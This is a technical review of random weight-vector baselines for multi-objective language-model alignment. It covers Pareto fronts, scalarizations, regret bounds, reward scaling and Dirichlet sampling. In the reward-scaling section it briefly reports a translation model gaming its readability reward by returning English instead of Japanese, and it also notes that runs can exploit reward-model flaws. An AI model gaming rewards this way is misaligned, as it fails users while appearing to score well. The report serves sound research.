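# Random weightings as baselines for judging multi-objective alignment methods

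## Reward weights and four uses of random weighting

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model on several scores at once. Developers want a chat assistant to answer the question, avoid helping with harm and often be brief. They usually have a separate reward model for each quality, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. But training maximizes a single number, so developers have to decide how much weight each score gets. Many papers propose rules for setting these weights or revising them during training. Random weighting is the simplest alternative. Developers draw the weights from a probability distribution, train the model and evaluate the result.

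A developer might have two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They agree on most prompts but conflict on requests for something dangerous or explicit, where the weights determine what the assistant does. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) includes a small demonstration with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and a sexually explicit request. The version trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright. The version trained with equal weights also declined to write explicit material but offered a romantic scene built on character and atmosphere, which is more helpful but carries more risk of harmful content.

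### Policies, weight vectors and the Pareto front

A *policy* is a model seen as a rule that produces responses to prompts. Its *reward vector* lists its average score on each objective over many prompts. A *weight vector* is a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. The *weight simplex* is the set of all possible weight vectors. It is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three, and each corner puts all the weight on one objective.

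*Scalarization* is any rule that turns a reward vector into one number to optimize. The usual rule is linear, the weighted sum

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

where r_i is the average reward on objective i, w_i is its weight and d is the number of objectives. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a common addition when fine-tuning language models. Some developers multiply instead of adding: at OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use helpfulness times safety as the reward, so a severely unsafe response earns nothing however helpful it is.

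Suppose our developer can reach only four policies, with scores from 0 to 10, and that training with a given weight vector always returns the policy with the highest weighted sum of scores.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Has the highest weighted sum when the helpfulness weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | above 0.71 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | between 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | below 0.29 |
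| 4 | 6 | 5 | never |

Policy 2 *dominates* Policy 4 because it scores higher on both objectives. The general definition requires only that a policy score at least as high as another on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives this definition for sequential decision problems. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable reward vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, here those of Policies 1, 2 and 3. Nobody who values both qualities has a reason to choose Policy 4. Choosing among the other three requires judging which quality matters more, and the weight vector expresses that judgement.

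It is an awkward way, though, because a large change in weight can have no effect while a small one changes the policy. With equal weights, Policy 2 has a weighted sum of 7 and each of the other policies has 5.5. Helpfulness weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 all return Policy 2, but moving from 0.70 to 0.72 replaces a balanced assistant with a lopsided one. Real fronts contain many more policies but show the same unevenness. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) describe how a small change in weight moves a point far along the front in some places and barely moves it in others.

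### Several policies, and how to choose their weights

Training more than one policy can serve users with different preferences. It can also help a developer who wants a single model but may be unable to choose the weights before seeing the results. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. The obvious weight vector is (0.75, 0.25), but the policy trained on it may not behave as the user had in mind.

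Roijers and colleagues distinguish two situations of this kind. In the first, the weights are unknown during training but become known later. Their example is a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the market price of pollution changes daily. Planners can prepare a set of policies in advance and pick one once they know the price. In the second, nobody can ever state the weights, perhaps because the decision belongs to a committee whose members disagree. People then inspect the finished policies and choose one, which is often easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

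The common alternative is to set some weights, train, look at the behaviour and adjust. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer sees only the results of the few settings tried, so an acceptable result can be far from the best one available. Guessing good weights is hard because outcomes need not change in proportion to them. Doubling the weight on a power station's output, for instance, does not reliably double the output. Hayes and colleagues also object that the procedure leaves engineers to make trade-offs that someone else should make.

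So a developer may want a *portfolio*, a small set of policies from which to pick the best one for each weight vector. Each policy requires its own training run. With the same number of runs, a good principled rule for choosing weights should find more useful policies than an engineer who tries varied weights. A random baseline tests this by replacing the method's weights with random ones and keeping everything else the same. If the method beats the baseline, its rule has contributed something. A tie means the benefit came from varying the weights, which takes almost no effort.

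In the four-policy example, a random baseline that trains one policy at each of three helpfulness weights, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has about a 21% chance of producing all of Policies 1, 2 and 3. A rule that found them every time would therefore be well worth having. With six draws, the chance rises to about 71%.

The phrase "random weighting" covers four procedures that differ in when the weights are drawn and in what they produce.

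### One draw per training run

Here the engineer draws a new weight vector for each training run and holds it fixed throughout the run, so K draws give K models. Kim and colleagues use this as a baseline, drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, the usual distribution for lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

Drawing weight vectors at random is the fair control for methods that choose which weight vectors to train. Kim and colleagues' PALM lays a grid over the weight simplex and trains a policy at a grid point only when it cannot certify that an existing policy is good enough there. It then discards redundant policies. Jiang and colleagues' SURF starts from evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring reward vectors, and adjusts the weights until those distances even out. Optimistic Linear Support, an older method, looks for a set of policies that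 contains a best one for every linear weighting. All three methods choose the weights but leave the underlying training procedure unchanged, so random draws replace exactly the part being tested.

A single model is the wrong baseline for a portfolio of policies, because the comparison mostly measures the advantage of having a choice. In the example, Policy 2 alone gives every user a weighted sum of 7. If users can choose among Policies 1, 2 and 3, and their weights are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average rises to about 7.6. But a carelessly chosen portfolio without Policy 3 also beats the single model, with an average of about 7.3.

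Evenly spaced weights are a better baseline and a very common one, but they also follow a fixed rule, and their success depends on where the grid falls. In the example, helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce all three useful policies, while 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would produce only one. In their language-model experiment, Jiang and colleagues compare SURF with evenly spaced weights and with a rewarded soup (a model made by averaging the parameters of models each trained on one reward), but not with random draws. Repeating random draws over many seeds shows how much of a result comes from lucky placement of the weights.

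The number of training runs also matters. Kim and colleagues compare portfolios of equal final size K, but the random baseline trains exactly K policies, while PALM trains more and prunes them to K. They report the extra runs. The jump from 21% to 71% in the example shows why a reader should look for them, since an engineer with random weights could also train six policies and keep three.

### A new draw at every training step

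In this procedure the weights change within a single run. Before each update of the model's parameters, the program draws a new weight vector and computes the weighted sum used for that update. Lin, Ye and colleagues proposed it in *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting* (2021) as a baseline for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together, such as labelling the parts of an indoor scene and estimating their depth. They draw one number per task from a standard normal distribution and apply the softmax function, which makes the numbers positive and scales them to sum to one.

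However many vectors the program draws, the outcome is one model, and its position is roughly predictable. The update is linear in the weights. At any given moment, then, the expected update under random weights equals the update under the average weights:

E[w₁g₁ + … + w_T g_T] = E[w₁]g₁ + … + E[w_T]g_T

where g_t is the gradient for task t, the direction in which the parameters should move for that task alone. With a symmetric draw, each of the T tasks has an average weight of 1/T. The procedure is therefore equal weighting with added noise. Lin and colleagues argue that the noise is useful in itself, because it helps training escape solutions that generalize poorly. In the four-policy example it would still lead to Policy 2 and never produce a portfolio.

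This baseline can fairly test only methods that adapt the weights during training. In multi-task learning, such methods put more weight on tasks that seem harder, judged by measures such as uncertainty or learning speed. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies the idea to language models and uses hypervolume (the volume of objective space that a set of policies dominates) to guide weight changes. It compares its method with three settings of fixed weights, one of them balanced.

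An adaptive method differs from equal weighting because its weights change and because a rule determines how they change. If it wins, either difference could be responsible. Weights redrawn at random at every step also change, but without that rule, which is why Lin and colleagues consider equal weighting insufficient as the sole baseline. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) omits this control. It evaluates nine algorithms for combining objectives in language-model training, from a plain weighted sum to several adaptive schemes, and none draws its weights at random.

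A single random weight vector kept for the whole run would mislead in the opposite direction. In the example, a uniform draw has a 57% chance of leading to Policy 1 or Policy 3. If it did, an adaptive method that settled on Policy 2 would look impressive merely for being balanced.

### One draw per prompt

A *steerable policy* takes the weight vector as an input and changes its responses to match. During training, the program draws a weight vector for each prompt, attaches it to the prompt, and scores the response with those same weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state the weights in words before the user's question, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The training loop in *One Model for All* (2026) draws a batch of vectors from a finite set and pairs each with one prompt.

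The code for this looks much like the code for drawing new weights at every training step, since both change the weights constantly and produce one model. But here the model receives the weights. A model that doesn't receive them can only learn a compromise for the average weight vector, which scores 7 in the example. An ideal steerable policy could respond like Policy 1, 2 or 3 depending on the weights, and so reach the portfolio's average of 7.6.

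These methods normally use random draws themselves, so the right baseline is less obvious. Lee and colleagues describe two earlier systems that fix the distribution before training starts. Panacea draws uniformly from the simplex with extra weight on the corners, and MO-ODPO draws from a Dirichlet distribution tuned by trying several settings. Lee and colleagues instead let the distribution shift during training towards the preferences on which the current policy performs worst. The fair control for their rule is the same steerable policy trained in the same way, but with draws from a fixed distribution.

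A model that never receives the weights would be a poor substitute for a random-weighting baseline, because the comparison would not separate the effect of the new distribution from the effect of steering itself. Separately trained models, one per weight vector, are a sensible reference for quality and resource use. But they change the number of models and the amount of training as well as the choice of preferences, so outperforming or underperforming them doesn't establish whether the adaptive distribution helped.

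### One draw per step of a black-box search

The oldest of these literatures is on black-box optimization, which has little to do with gradient-based training. The goal is to find good inputs to a function that you can evaluate but not inspect, and each evaluation takes time or money. In *A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations*, Paria, Kandasamy and Póczos (2018) give the example of drug discovery, where a chemist wants a molecule with high solubility, high potency and low toxicity, and each evaluation is a laboratory experiment. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment.

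The ParEGO algorithm extends this to several objectives by drawing a weight vector uniformly from the simplex at each iteration. It uses those weights to combine each past result into a single score, then uses the scores to choose the next experiment. Because the weights keep changing, the experiments spread along the Pareto front. Paria and colleagues explain that maximizing the average score over all weight vectors would not achieve this, because a single compromise point can maximize that average, so the search would not need to explore other points. ParEGO is still used as a comparison method, for example in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* (2026), alongside a second algorithm that also draws its weights at random.

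Random scalarization is the fair control for search rules that consider the whole front at each step, such as those that pick the experiment with the largest expected gain in hypervolume or the greatest reduction in uncertainty about the front. *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations* (2023) provides a clean test by running one search algorithm in two versions, one that draws a new weight vector at each iteration and one that takes an expectation over weight vectors. The gap between them was modest when every evaluation measured all objectives together. When the search could evaluate objectives separately, the version that took the expectation did much better, probably because some random vectors put too much weight on an objective that was slow to evaluate and easy to learn, so the search concentrated on it. The random version was still a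 fair baseline, since its weights came from a Sobol' sequence, which spreads points over the simplex more evenly than independent draws do.

Choosing the experiments themselves at random would have been the wrong control, because that also removes the statistical model, and any benefit from the model would then be credited to the principled rule. ParEGO's record is also not good evidence about portfolios of language models. In a black-box search, an unlucky weight vector uses up only one evaluation, and the result still improves the statistical model that guides every later choice. When each training run uses a single draw, an unlucky vector wastes a whole model, and the next run usually starts from scratch.

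## Why randomly drawn weights can cover a Pareto front

Most of the theory about random weights comes from black-box optimization, where the search draws new weights for each evaluation. The search succeeds if the evaluated points lie all along the Pareto front, whatever weights produced them. This depends at least as much on the scalarization as on the random draws.

### The loop, and a regret that averages over weights

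Knowles (2006) tested the ParEGO algorithm on nine functions, with budgets of 100 and about 250 evaluations. After rescoring the past results with the new weights, ParEGO fits one Gaussian process to the scores. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function's value at untried inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. ParEGO then evaluates the input that looks most promising under this model.

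Paria and colleagues model first and combine afterwards. Each iteration of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each objective, using all results so far.
2. Draw a weight vector from a distribution that the user chose in advance, the prior.
3. For every candidate input, take an optimistic estimate of each objective (the prediction plus a multiple of its uncertainty) and combine the estimates using the weights.
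4. Evaluate the candidate with the highest combined score and add the result to the data.

Several models cost more computing time than ParEGO's single one. In return, Paria and colleagues could prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, which ParEGO lacks. They define the regret of a set X of evaluated inputs as

R(X) = E_w[ max over all x of s_w(f(x)) − max over x in X of s_w(f(x)) ]

where f(x) is the vector of objectives at input x, s_w is the scalarization with weights w, and E_w is the average over the prior. For each weight vector, the bracket is the difference between the best achievable score and the best score in the set. Take the four policies of the previous section, with weighted sums and a helpfulness weight spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Policy 2 alone has a regret of 0.57. Policies 1 and 2 together have 0.29, and adding Policy 3 brings the regret to zero.

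The prior over weights determines how much each part of the front contributes to the regret. A chemist who would never give patients a very toxic drug can put little probability on the weights that favour such drugs, so poor coverage of that region barely raises the regret. To cover the whole front, Paria and colleagues suggest a flat Dirichlet distribution. They prove that for common choices of model, the regret summed over T iterations grows slightly faster than √T, so the average per iteration shrinks towards zero, and R(X) with it. The proof works for any scalarization that rises when all objectives rise and has no sudden jumps, but it assumes that the objectives behave like draws from known Gaussian processes.

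In experiments that included tuning a face detector with 27 thresholds, their algorithm's regret was lower than or similar to that of ParEGO and other methods. Some of that lead probably comes from the prior, because the algorithm concentrated on the region used to calculate regret, while ParEGO spread its evaluations over the whole front.

### A policy that no weighted sum selects

A regret of zero means full coverage only as measured by the chosen scalarization. Suppose a developer can reach three policies, with reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest sum. A million random weight vectors would return only the two extreme policies, and the regret, computed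 with weighted sums, would still be zero.

Maximizing a weighted sum cannot select (0.4, 0.4) because that point sits in a dent in the front, below the line that joins the other two policies. All reward vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum moves that line outward until it last touches the achievable set. The line can touch the front where the front bulges outward, but not inside a dent. *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* (Zhang, 2024) recounts that scalarization lost much of its appeal in multi-objective optimization because of this failure.

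The dent matters less if the developer may mix policies. An assistant could flip a fair coin before each response to choose between the first and second policies. Its average rewards would be (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). So if only averages count, mixing fills in every dent. But each of the assistant's responses would still score zero on one objective, so someone who needs every response to be passable on both has a reason to want the third policy.

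Fronts without dents have a milder problem. Suppose a front bulges only slightly, as r₁^1.2 + r₂^1.2 = 1 does, and the first objective is given nine evenly spaced weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lead to policies that score below 0.015 on the first objective, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 lead to policies that score below 0.015 on the second. Only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give any compromise, at roughly (0.12, 0.93), (0.56, 0.56) and (0.93, 0.12). Das and Dennis pointed out in the 1990s that, in general, evenly spread weights give unevenly spread solutions. Uniform random draws have the same weakness because they are spread over the weights, not over the front.

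### Replacing the sum with a minimum

The usual remedy for dents is the *Tchebycheff scalarization* (also spelled Chebyshev), which scores a policy by its worst weighted objective:

s_w(r) = min over i of w_i (r_i − z_i)

Here z is a reference point, a reward vector at or below everything of interest. A close relative comes from Golovin and Zhang's *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020). The *hypervolume scalarization* divides where Tchebycheff multiplies:

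s_v(r) = min over i of (r_i − z_i) / v_i

The vector v is a direction in objective space, a list of positive numbers whose squares sum to one. Golovin and Zhang also raise the result to the power k, the number of objectives. This matters for their proof but doesn't change which policy scores highest.

With the reference point at (0, 0) and equal entries in v, each about 0.71, the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0. The policy (0.4, 0.4) scores highest, at 0.4/0.71, or about 0.57.

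Suppose we start at the reference point and move a distance c in direction v, so that our position on objective i is c·v_i above the reference. A policy matches or beats this position if c·v_i is at most r_i − z_i for every objective, or equivalently if c is at most the smallest (r_i − z_i)/v_i. The score is therefore the distance we can move before the policy is worse than our position on some objective. If the ray crosses the front, the policy at the crossing point has the highest score, whether or not the front bulges there. Every point on the front above the reference therefore has a direction that selects it.

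With the reference point at (0, 0), the two extreme policies score zero in every direction. If we lower it to (−0.1, −0.1), a uniformly drawn direction selects each extreme policy about one time in eight and (0.4, 0.4) about three quarters of the time.

The Tchebycheff scalarization can reach the same points, because setting w_i = 1/v_i turns one formula into the other. In this form, however, the rewards at the selected point are inversely proportional to the weights, so a large weight on an objective leads to a *low* reward on it. With two objectives, inverting and rescaling a direction only swaps its two entries, so uniform draws work equally well under either formula. With three or more, the inversion changes the distribution, and uniform draws of w no longer spread evenly over directions. Golovin and Zhang cite Das and Dennis for the criticism that Tchebycheff solutions lack diversity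 and uniformity.

### Hypervolume as an average over random directions

Golovin and Zhang chose their formula for its connection to hypervolume, the dominated volume above the reference point. For a set Y of reward vectors they prove that

HV(Y) = c_k · E_v[ max over r in Y of min over i of ((r_i − z_i)/v_i)^k ]

where E_v averages over directions drawn uniformly and c_k is a constant that depends only on k.

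The derivation measures a volume by sweeping rays across it from the reference point. A single policy dominates a box with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at its reward vector. A ray in direction v leaves this box after a distance of min (r_i − z_i)/v_i, as above. Several policies dominate the union of their boxes. Every box contains the start of the ray, so the ray's length inside the union is the maximum of its lengths inside the individual boxes. A thin cone of length ρ has a volume proportional to ρ^k, and adding up the cones in all directions gives the total volume. The constant c_k can be found by applying the formula to a ball of radius 1 centred on the reference point. Every ray then has length 1, so c_k equals the volume of the part of the ball where all coordinates, measured from the reference point, are positive. For two objectives, this is π/4.

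We can check this with the policy (0.4, 0.4). With the reference point at (0, 0), it dominates a square of area 0.16. Rays from the reference point to the square's boundary range in length from 0.4 along the sides to 0.57 along the diagonal, and their average squared length is 0.204. Multiplying that average by π/4 gives 0.16, the area of the square.

By the identity, Paria and colleagues' regret under the hypervolume scalarization with uniform directions is proportional to the *hypervolume regret*, the amount by which a set's hypervolume falls short of the whole front's. With this scalarization, zero regret implies that the set covers the whole front, including its dents. Golovin and Zhang use this to prove that Bayesian optimization with random hypervolume scalarizations converges to the entire front.

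They prove a similar result for any other single-objective optimizer. If the optimizer gets within ε of the best score in each random direction, then enough directions bring the hypervolume to within a multiple of ε of the maximum. However, the number of directions in their bound grows like 1/ε^(k+1) for k objectives, so two objectives and an ε of 0.1 require a thousand runs before counting the constants. They believe the bound can be improved, but most likely only by changing the algorithm.

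In their own experiments, on pairs of standard test functions, the hypervolume scalarization did slightly better than the weighted sum. The difference was hard to see when the front had almost no dents.

### How fast the coverage improves

Zhang (2024) studies how quickly random directions cover a front under ideal conditions, where every scalarized problem is solved exactly. According to the informal version of the main theorem, T uniformly random directions achieve a hypervolume regret of order T^(−1/k) for k objectives, and no algorithm does better asymptotically, even an adaptive one that chooses each new point after looking at the earlier ones. At this rate, halving the regret takes four times as many points with two objectives, eight times with three and 32 times with five.

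The upper bound relies on Golovin and Zhang's identity, which expresses hypervolume as an average over all directions. The T random directions are a sample from them. In each sampled direction, the chosen set contains the best possible point, so it has no regret there. The sample may still be unrepresentative, and Zhang bounds that risk with the tools that learning theorists use to bound the gap between training error and test error. For the lower bound, Zhang constructs a front with so many well-separated points that any T of them leave much of it uncovered.

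The formal theorems are looser than the informal version. For k objectives, they give an upper bound of order T^(−1/(k+1)) for random directions and a lower bound of order T^(−1/(k−1)) for every algorithm. Zhang calls these matching up to a small constant in the denominator of the exponent. That is reasonable for ten objectives but generous for two, a common case in alignment, where the bounds are T^(−1/3) and T^(−1). With two objectives, the formal bounds don't rule out a method with a much better guarantee than random directions.

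Zhang's experiments compare the hypervolume, Tchebycheff and weighted-sum scalarizations using the same kind of random draws. With three objectives and fronts known in advance, the hypervolume and Tchebycheff scalarizations converged quickly. The weighted sum lagged, even on fronts that bulge outward, and on one dented front, drawing more weights didn't reduce its regret at all. Tchebycheff sometimes beat hypervolume on bulging fronts, so neither is best on every front.

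A second set of experiments uses linear bandits, in which each reward is a linear function of the chosen action plus noise. Zhang made the objectives conflict and ran 100 or 200 rounds with 2, 6 and 10 objectives. The hypervolume scalarization consistently did best and the weighted sum worst, though the latter was still fairly good with up to five objectives. These fronts had no dents, and Zhang attributes the weighted sum's trouble to uneven curvature. This is the same spacing problem as before, and it gets worse with more objectives.

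Zhang also compared random hypervolume scalarizations with a standard rule that picks the experiment with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. The two were competitive on pairs of test functions with 8 to 24 input variables, over 160 iterations and only five repeats. The expected-gain rule favoured the middle of the front, while random directions explored the ends more. Zhang claims that scalarization is a simple, competitive baseline that is easy to run in parallel, but not that it is the best approach. The weights do not depend on earlier results, so all the runs can start at once.

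### From thousands of points to a few training runs

A developer who fine-tunes language models can often do only three to ten runs, and a statement about the limit of many runs is of little use for such small numbers. It also leaves out constant factors, which can amount to a difference of several models.

A straight front shows how much hypervolume random placement loses. Suppose the front consists of all reward vectors with r₁ + r₂ = 1, and the reference point is (0, 0). If T policies are at the best possible positions, which are evenly spaced, they miss 1/(T + 1) of the front's hypervolume. If their positions are independent and uniformly random, they miss 2/(T + 2) on average.

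| Number of policies | Share missed with the best spacing | Average share missed with random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

Both losses shrink in proportion to 1/T, so the two approaches are equally good by the theorem's standard, but random placement needs exactly twice as many policies for the same average result. A principled rule that achieved the best spacing could replace ten training runs with five, a real gain that no asymptotic theorem rules out. With 100 policies, the same rule would recover only about one per cent of the hypervolume.

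Small samples are also more likely to miss a policy by chance. In the example with the dent and the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), three random directions select all three policies 7% of the time, compared with 53% for ten directions.

The theorem also assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for each direction. Reinforcement learning on a language model does not guarantee this. A run can stop early, converge to a mediocre policy or exploit a flaw in the reward model, which leaves a gap in the portfolio that the choice of direction did not cause.

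Most importantly, the guarantee does not cover the weighted sum, which alignment methods usually optimize. On the straight front, any unequal weights lead to (1, 0) or (0, 1), as Zhang points out for perfectly opposed objectives. Those two policies dominate no area above the reference point (0, 0), so random weighted sums would miss all the hypervolume in the table's example.

Switching language-model training from a weighted sum to the hypervolume scalarization also takes more than replacing the formula. With a weighted sum, the trainer can score each response separately, because the weighted sum of the average rewards equals the average of the weighted sums. The hypervolume scalarization takes a minimum, and the minimum of the average rewards can differ from the average of the minimums. If one response earns (1, 0) and another earns (0, 1), the average rewards are (0.5, 0.5) and their minimum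 is 0.5, but the minimum for each response is 0. A trainer that applied the formula to each response separately would therefore be optimizing a different goal.

### Random draws when the set is small

*Top-k Pareto Bandits* (Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues, July 2026) directly tests random scalarization on small sets. In its bandit experiment, a program repeatedly picks a small set of options, called a slate, from a larger pool. Each option has an unknown average reward vector, and the program sees noisy rewards for the options it picks. The slate's score is its hypervolume. In the two-objective version, the program picks 3 of 36 options in each of 2,000 rounds.

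Their own algorithm, THV-UCB, builds each slate greedily. It starts with the option that has the largest hypervolume under optimistic estimates, then repeatedly adds the one that would increase the slate's hypervolume most. They compare it with several kinds of scalarization and other methods. The results below are hypervolumes near the end of the two-objective runs, averaged over ten seeds.

| How the program chooses the slate | Straight front | "Concave" front | "Convex" front | Two clusters |
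|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy hypervolume gain (THV-UCB) | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random hypervolume direction for each option | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| One random hypervolume direction for the whole slate | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Weighted sum with fixed equal weights | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum with one random draw for the whole slate | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
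| Options chosen at random | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Random weighted sums did no better than blind choice on the straight front, and they did worse than fixed equal weights on all four fronts. Gutowski and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of random weights. But the program drew one weight vector per slate and took the three highest scorers, which tend to be close together on the front. A developer who trained three policies on the same weight vector would get a similarly redundant portfolio. Drawing a separate direction for each option helped a great deal. With the hypervolume scalarization, it gave a higher average than a single draw in all sixteen combinations of front shape and number of objectives.

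Even with separate draws, the random method lost to greedy selection. With two objectives, THV-UCB achieved 12% to 17% more hypervolume, depending on the front. On the straight front with five objectives and slates of six, the lead was 79%. (The paper's text gives 27% for the straight front with two objectives, but that is the lead over a Tchebycheff method, which was not the closest competitor.) A principled rule should have this kind of advantage in a small set, because each greedy choice accounts for the options already in the slate, while independent draws can land close together.

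The comparison somewhat disadvantages random methods because it scores each slate separately. If the program misses a region in one round and covers it in the next, the region still counts as missed, whereas Zhang's theorem counts every point collected so far. The fronts also favor weighted sums. The front labeled "concave" is actually a quarter circle that bulges outward, and none of the four has a dent where a weighted sum would miss good options. Gutowski and colleagues did not test a weighted sum with weights drawn separately at random for each option, which would have been the closest counterpart to a portfolio of language models trained on random weights.

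## Setting up a random-weight baseline

A random baseline for a portfolio method is easy to build, but careless choices can produce one that almost any method would beat.

### Put the rewards on a common scale

Reward models return numbers on arbitrary scales. Suppose the first reward's standard deviation across responses is ten times the second's. If their weights are w₁ and 1 − w₁, the two rewards have equal influence on the weighted sum when 10w₁ = 1 − w₁, which gives w₁ = 1/11. If w₁ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first reward has more influence in about 91% of draws. The second has at least three quarters of the influence in only about 3% of draws, compared with 25% if the scales matched.

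Real rewards can differ even more in scale. In a mathematics task that Kim and colleagues used, helpfulness scores ran from −25.38 to 11.06 and brevity scores from 0 to 0.73. Based on these ranges, the two rewards would count equally at a helpfulness weight of 0.02, so they rescaled both before training.

GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, then normalizes each response's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, it normalizes only their sum, so the reward that varies most still dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly each reward correlates with the resulting training signal. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, as in their simulation, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained models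 to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by returning a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. When they standardized each reward before adding them, the model wrote in Japanese.

*Standardization* subtracts a reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For a task with four rewards, Kim and colleagues estimated both from 2,000 responses by the starting model and kept them fixed. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines yes-or-no scores with continuous ones, also keeps them fixed, because statistics recomputed during training fluctuate as the policy changes and make learning unstable. Recomputing them would also change what a given weight means during a run.

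Standardization works badly for rewards that rarely vary. A safety score that is 1 for 99% of responses and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so each failure lands about ten standard deviations below the mean and can outweigh everything else in its batch. *Quark Medical Alignment* clips extreme values, which limits this effect but makes bad and terrible responses look the same. Ichihara and colleagues standardize within each prompt's group of responses, so a trivial difference in harmlessness between two answers about cooking can count as much as a serious one between two answers about weapons.

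One objection in principle is that standardizing each component separately erases their relative sizes. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids it for this reason and divides all components by one common number instead. This makes sense if an engineer set the relative sizes deliberately. In a random baseline, the weights are supposed to set them, so erasing the original sizes is usually the aim. Either way, the baseline and the tested method need the same scaling.

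*Min–max scaling* maps the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1, so it is sensitive to outliers. If nearly all the helpfulness scores above lay between 0 and 10, they would take up only 27% of the new scale, and helpfulness would count for less than its nominal weight. For two tasks, Kim and colleagues took the minimum and maximum from the average rewards of policies at 100 separate weight vectors, not from individual responses. This range is more relevant to trade-offs because it measures how far the weights can move each average. But finding it requires many policies in advance, which was practical for them because they mixed existing models at decoding time instead of training new ones.

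*Ranks* replace each score with its position in the batch. They don't require a known range, and outliers don't distort them, but they discard the size of differences. For example, instructions for a weapon might rank one place below a mildly rude reply. A policy that maximizes average rank also might not maximize average reward. Lee and colleagues use smoothed ranks only to decide which preferences to train on, and train the policy on raw rewards. Their fronts barely changed when they replaced the ranks with min–max scaling.

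### Choose a distribution for the weights

No distribution over weights can substitute for scaling, as *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) points out about its own uniform draws. Once the scales match, the standard choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*, whose density at a weight vector w is proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) × w₂^(α₂−1) × … × w_d^(α_d−1)

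The positive numbers α₁ to α_d are the Dirichlet distribution's concentration parameters. Developers usually set them all to the same value α so that no objective has an advantage.

We can sample weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution by drawing one number per objective from a gamma distribution with shape α, then dividing each number by their total. When α is 1, each gamma number can be computed as −ln(u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, uniform draws of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 have negative logarithms of 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which give weights of 0.29, 0.67 and 0.04.

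A concentration of 1 makes all weight vectors equally likely. Lower values push draws towards the corners and edges of the simplex, and higher values pull them towards the centre. The figures below are for two objectives.

| Method of drawing the weights | One objective gets over 90% | Both get 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, concentration 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| Dirichlet, concentration 1 | 20% | 20% |
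| Dirichlet, concentration 5 | 0.2% | 47% |
| Softmax of standard normal draws | 12% | 23% |
| Uniform numbers divided by their sum | 11% | 33% |

The last two rows are common shortcuts, but neither samples uniformly from the simplex. Lin and colleagues tried the softmax of normal draws as one of five distributions in multi-task learning. Its density is nearly flat in the middle of the simplex but falls towards the corners. Dividing uniform numbers by their sum concentrates the weights more strongly near the centre.

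Even a truly uniform draw is rarely lopsided when there are many objectives. With d objectives, the chance that one gets over 90% of the weight is d × 0.1^(d−1), which is 20% for two objectives, 3% for three and 0.4% for four. If one-sided preferences matter, the baseline needs a lower concentration or some weightings that put all the weight on one objective. For this reason, Kim and colleagues drew the test weights for their four-reward task from two distributions, 30 vectors with a concentration of 1 and 20 with a concentration of 0.25. A baseline drawn with a concentration of 5 would be at a disadvantage in such a test.

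A concentration of 1 is a reasonable default for a portfolio. Choosing a concentration for steerable policies is harder because the best value can differ between pairs of objectives.

### Decide on corners and spacing

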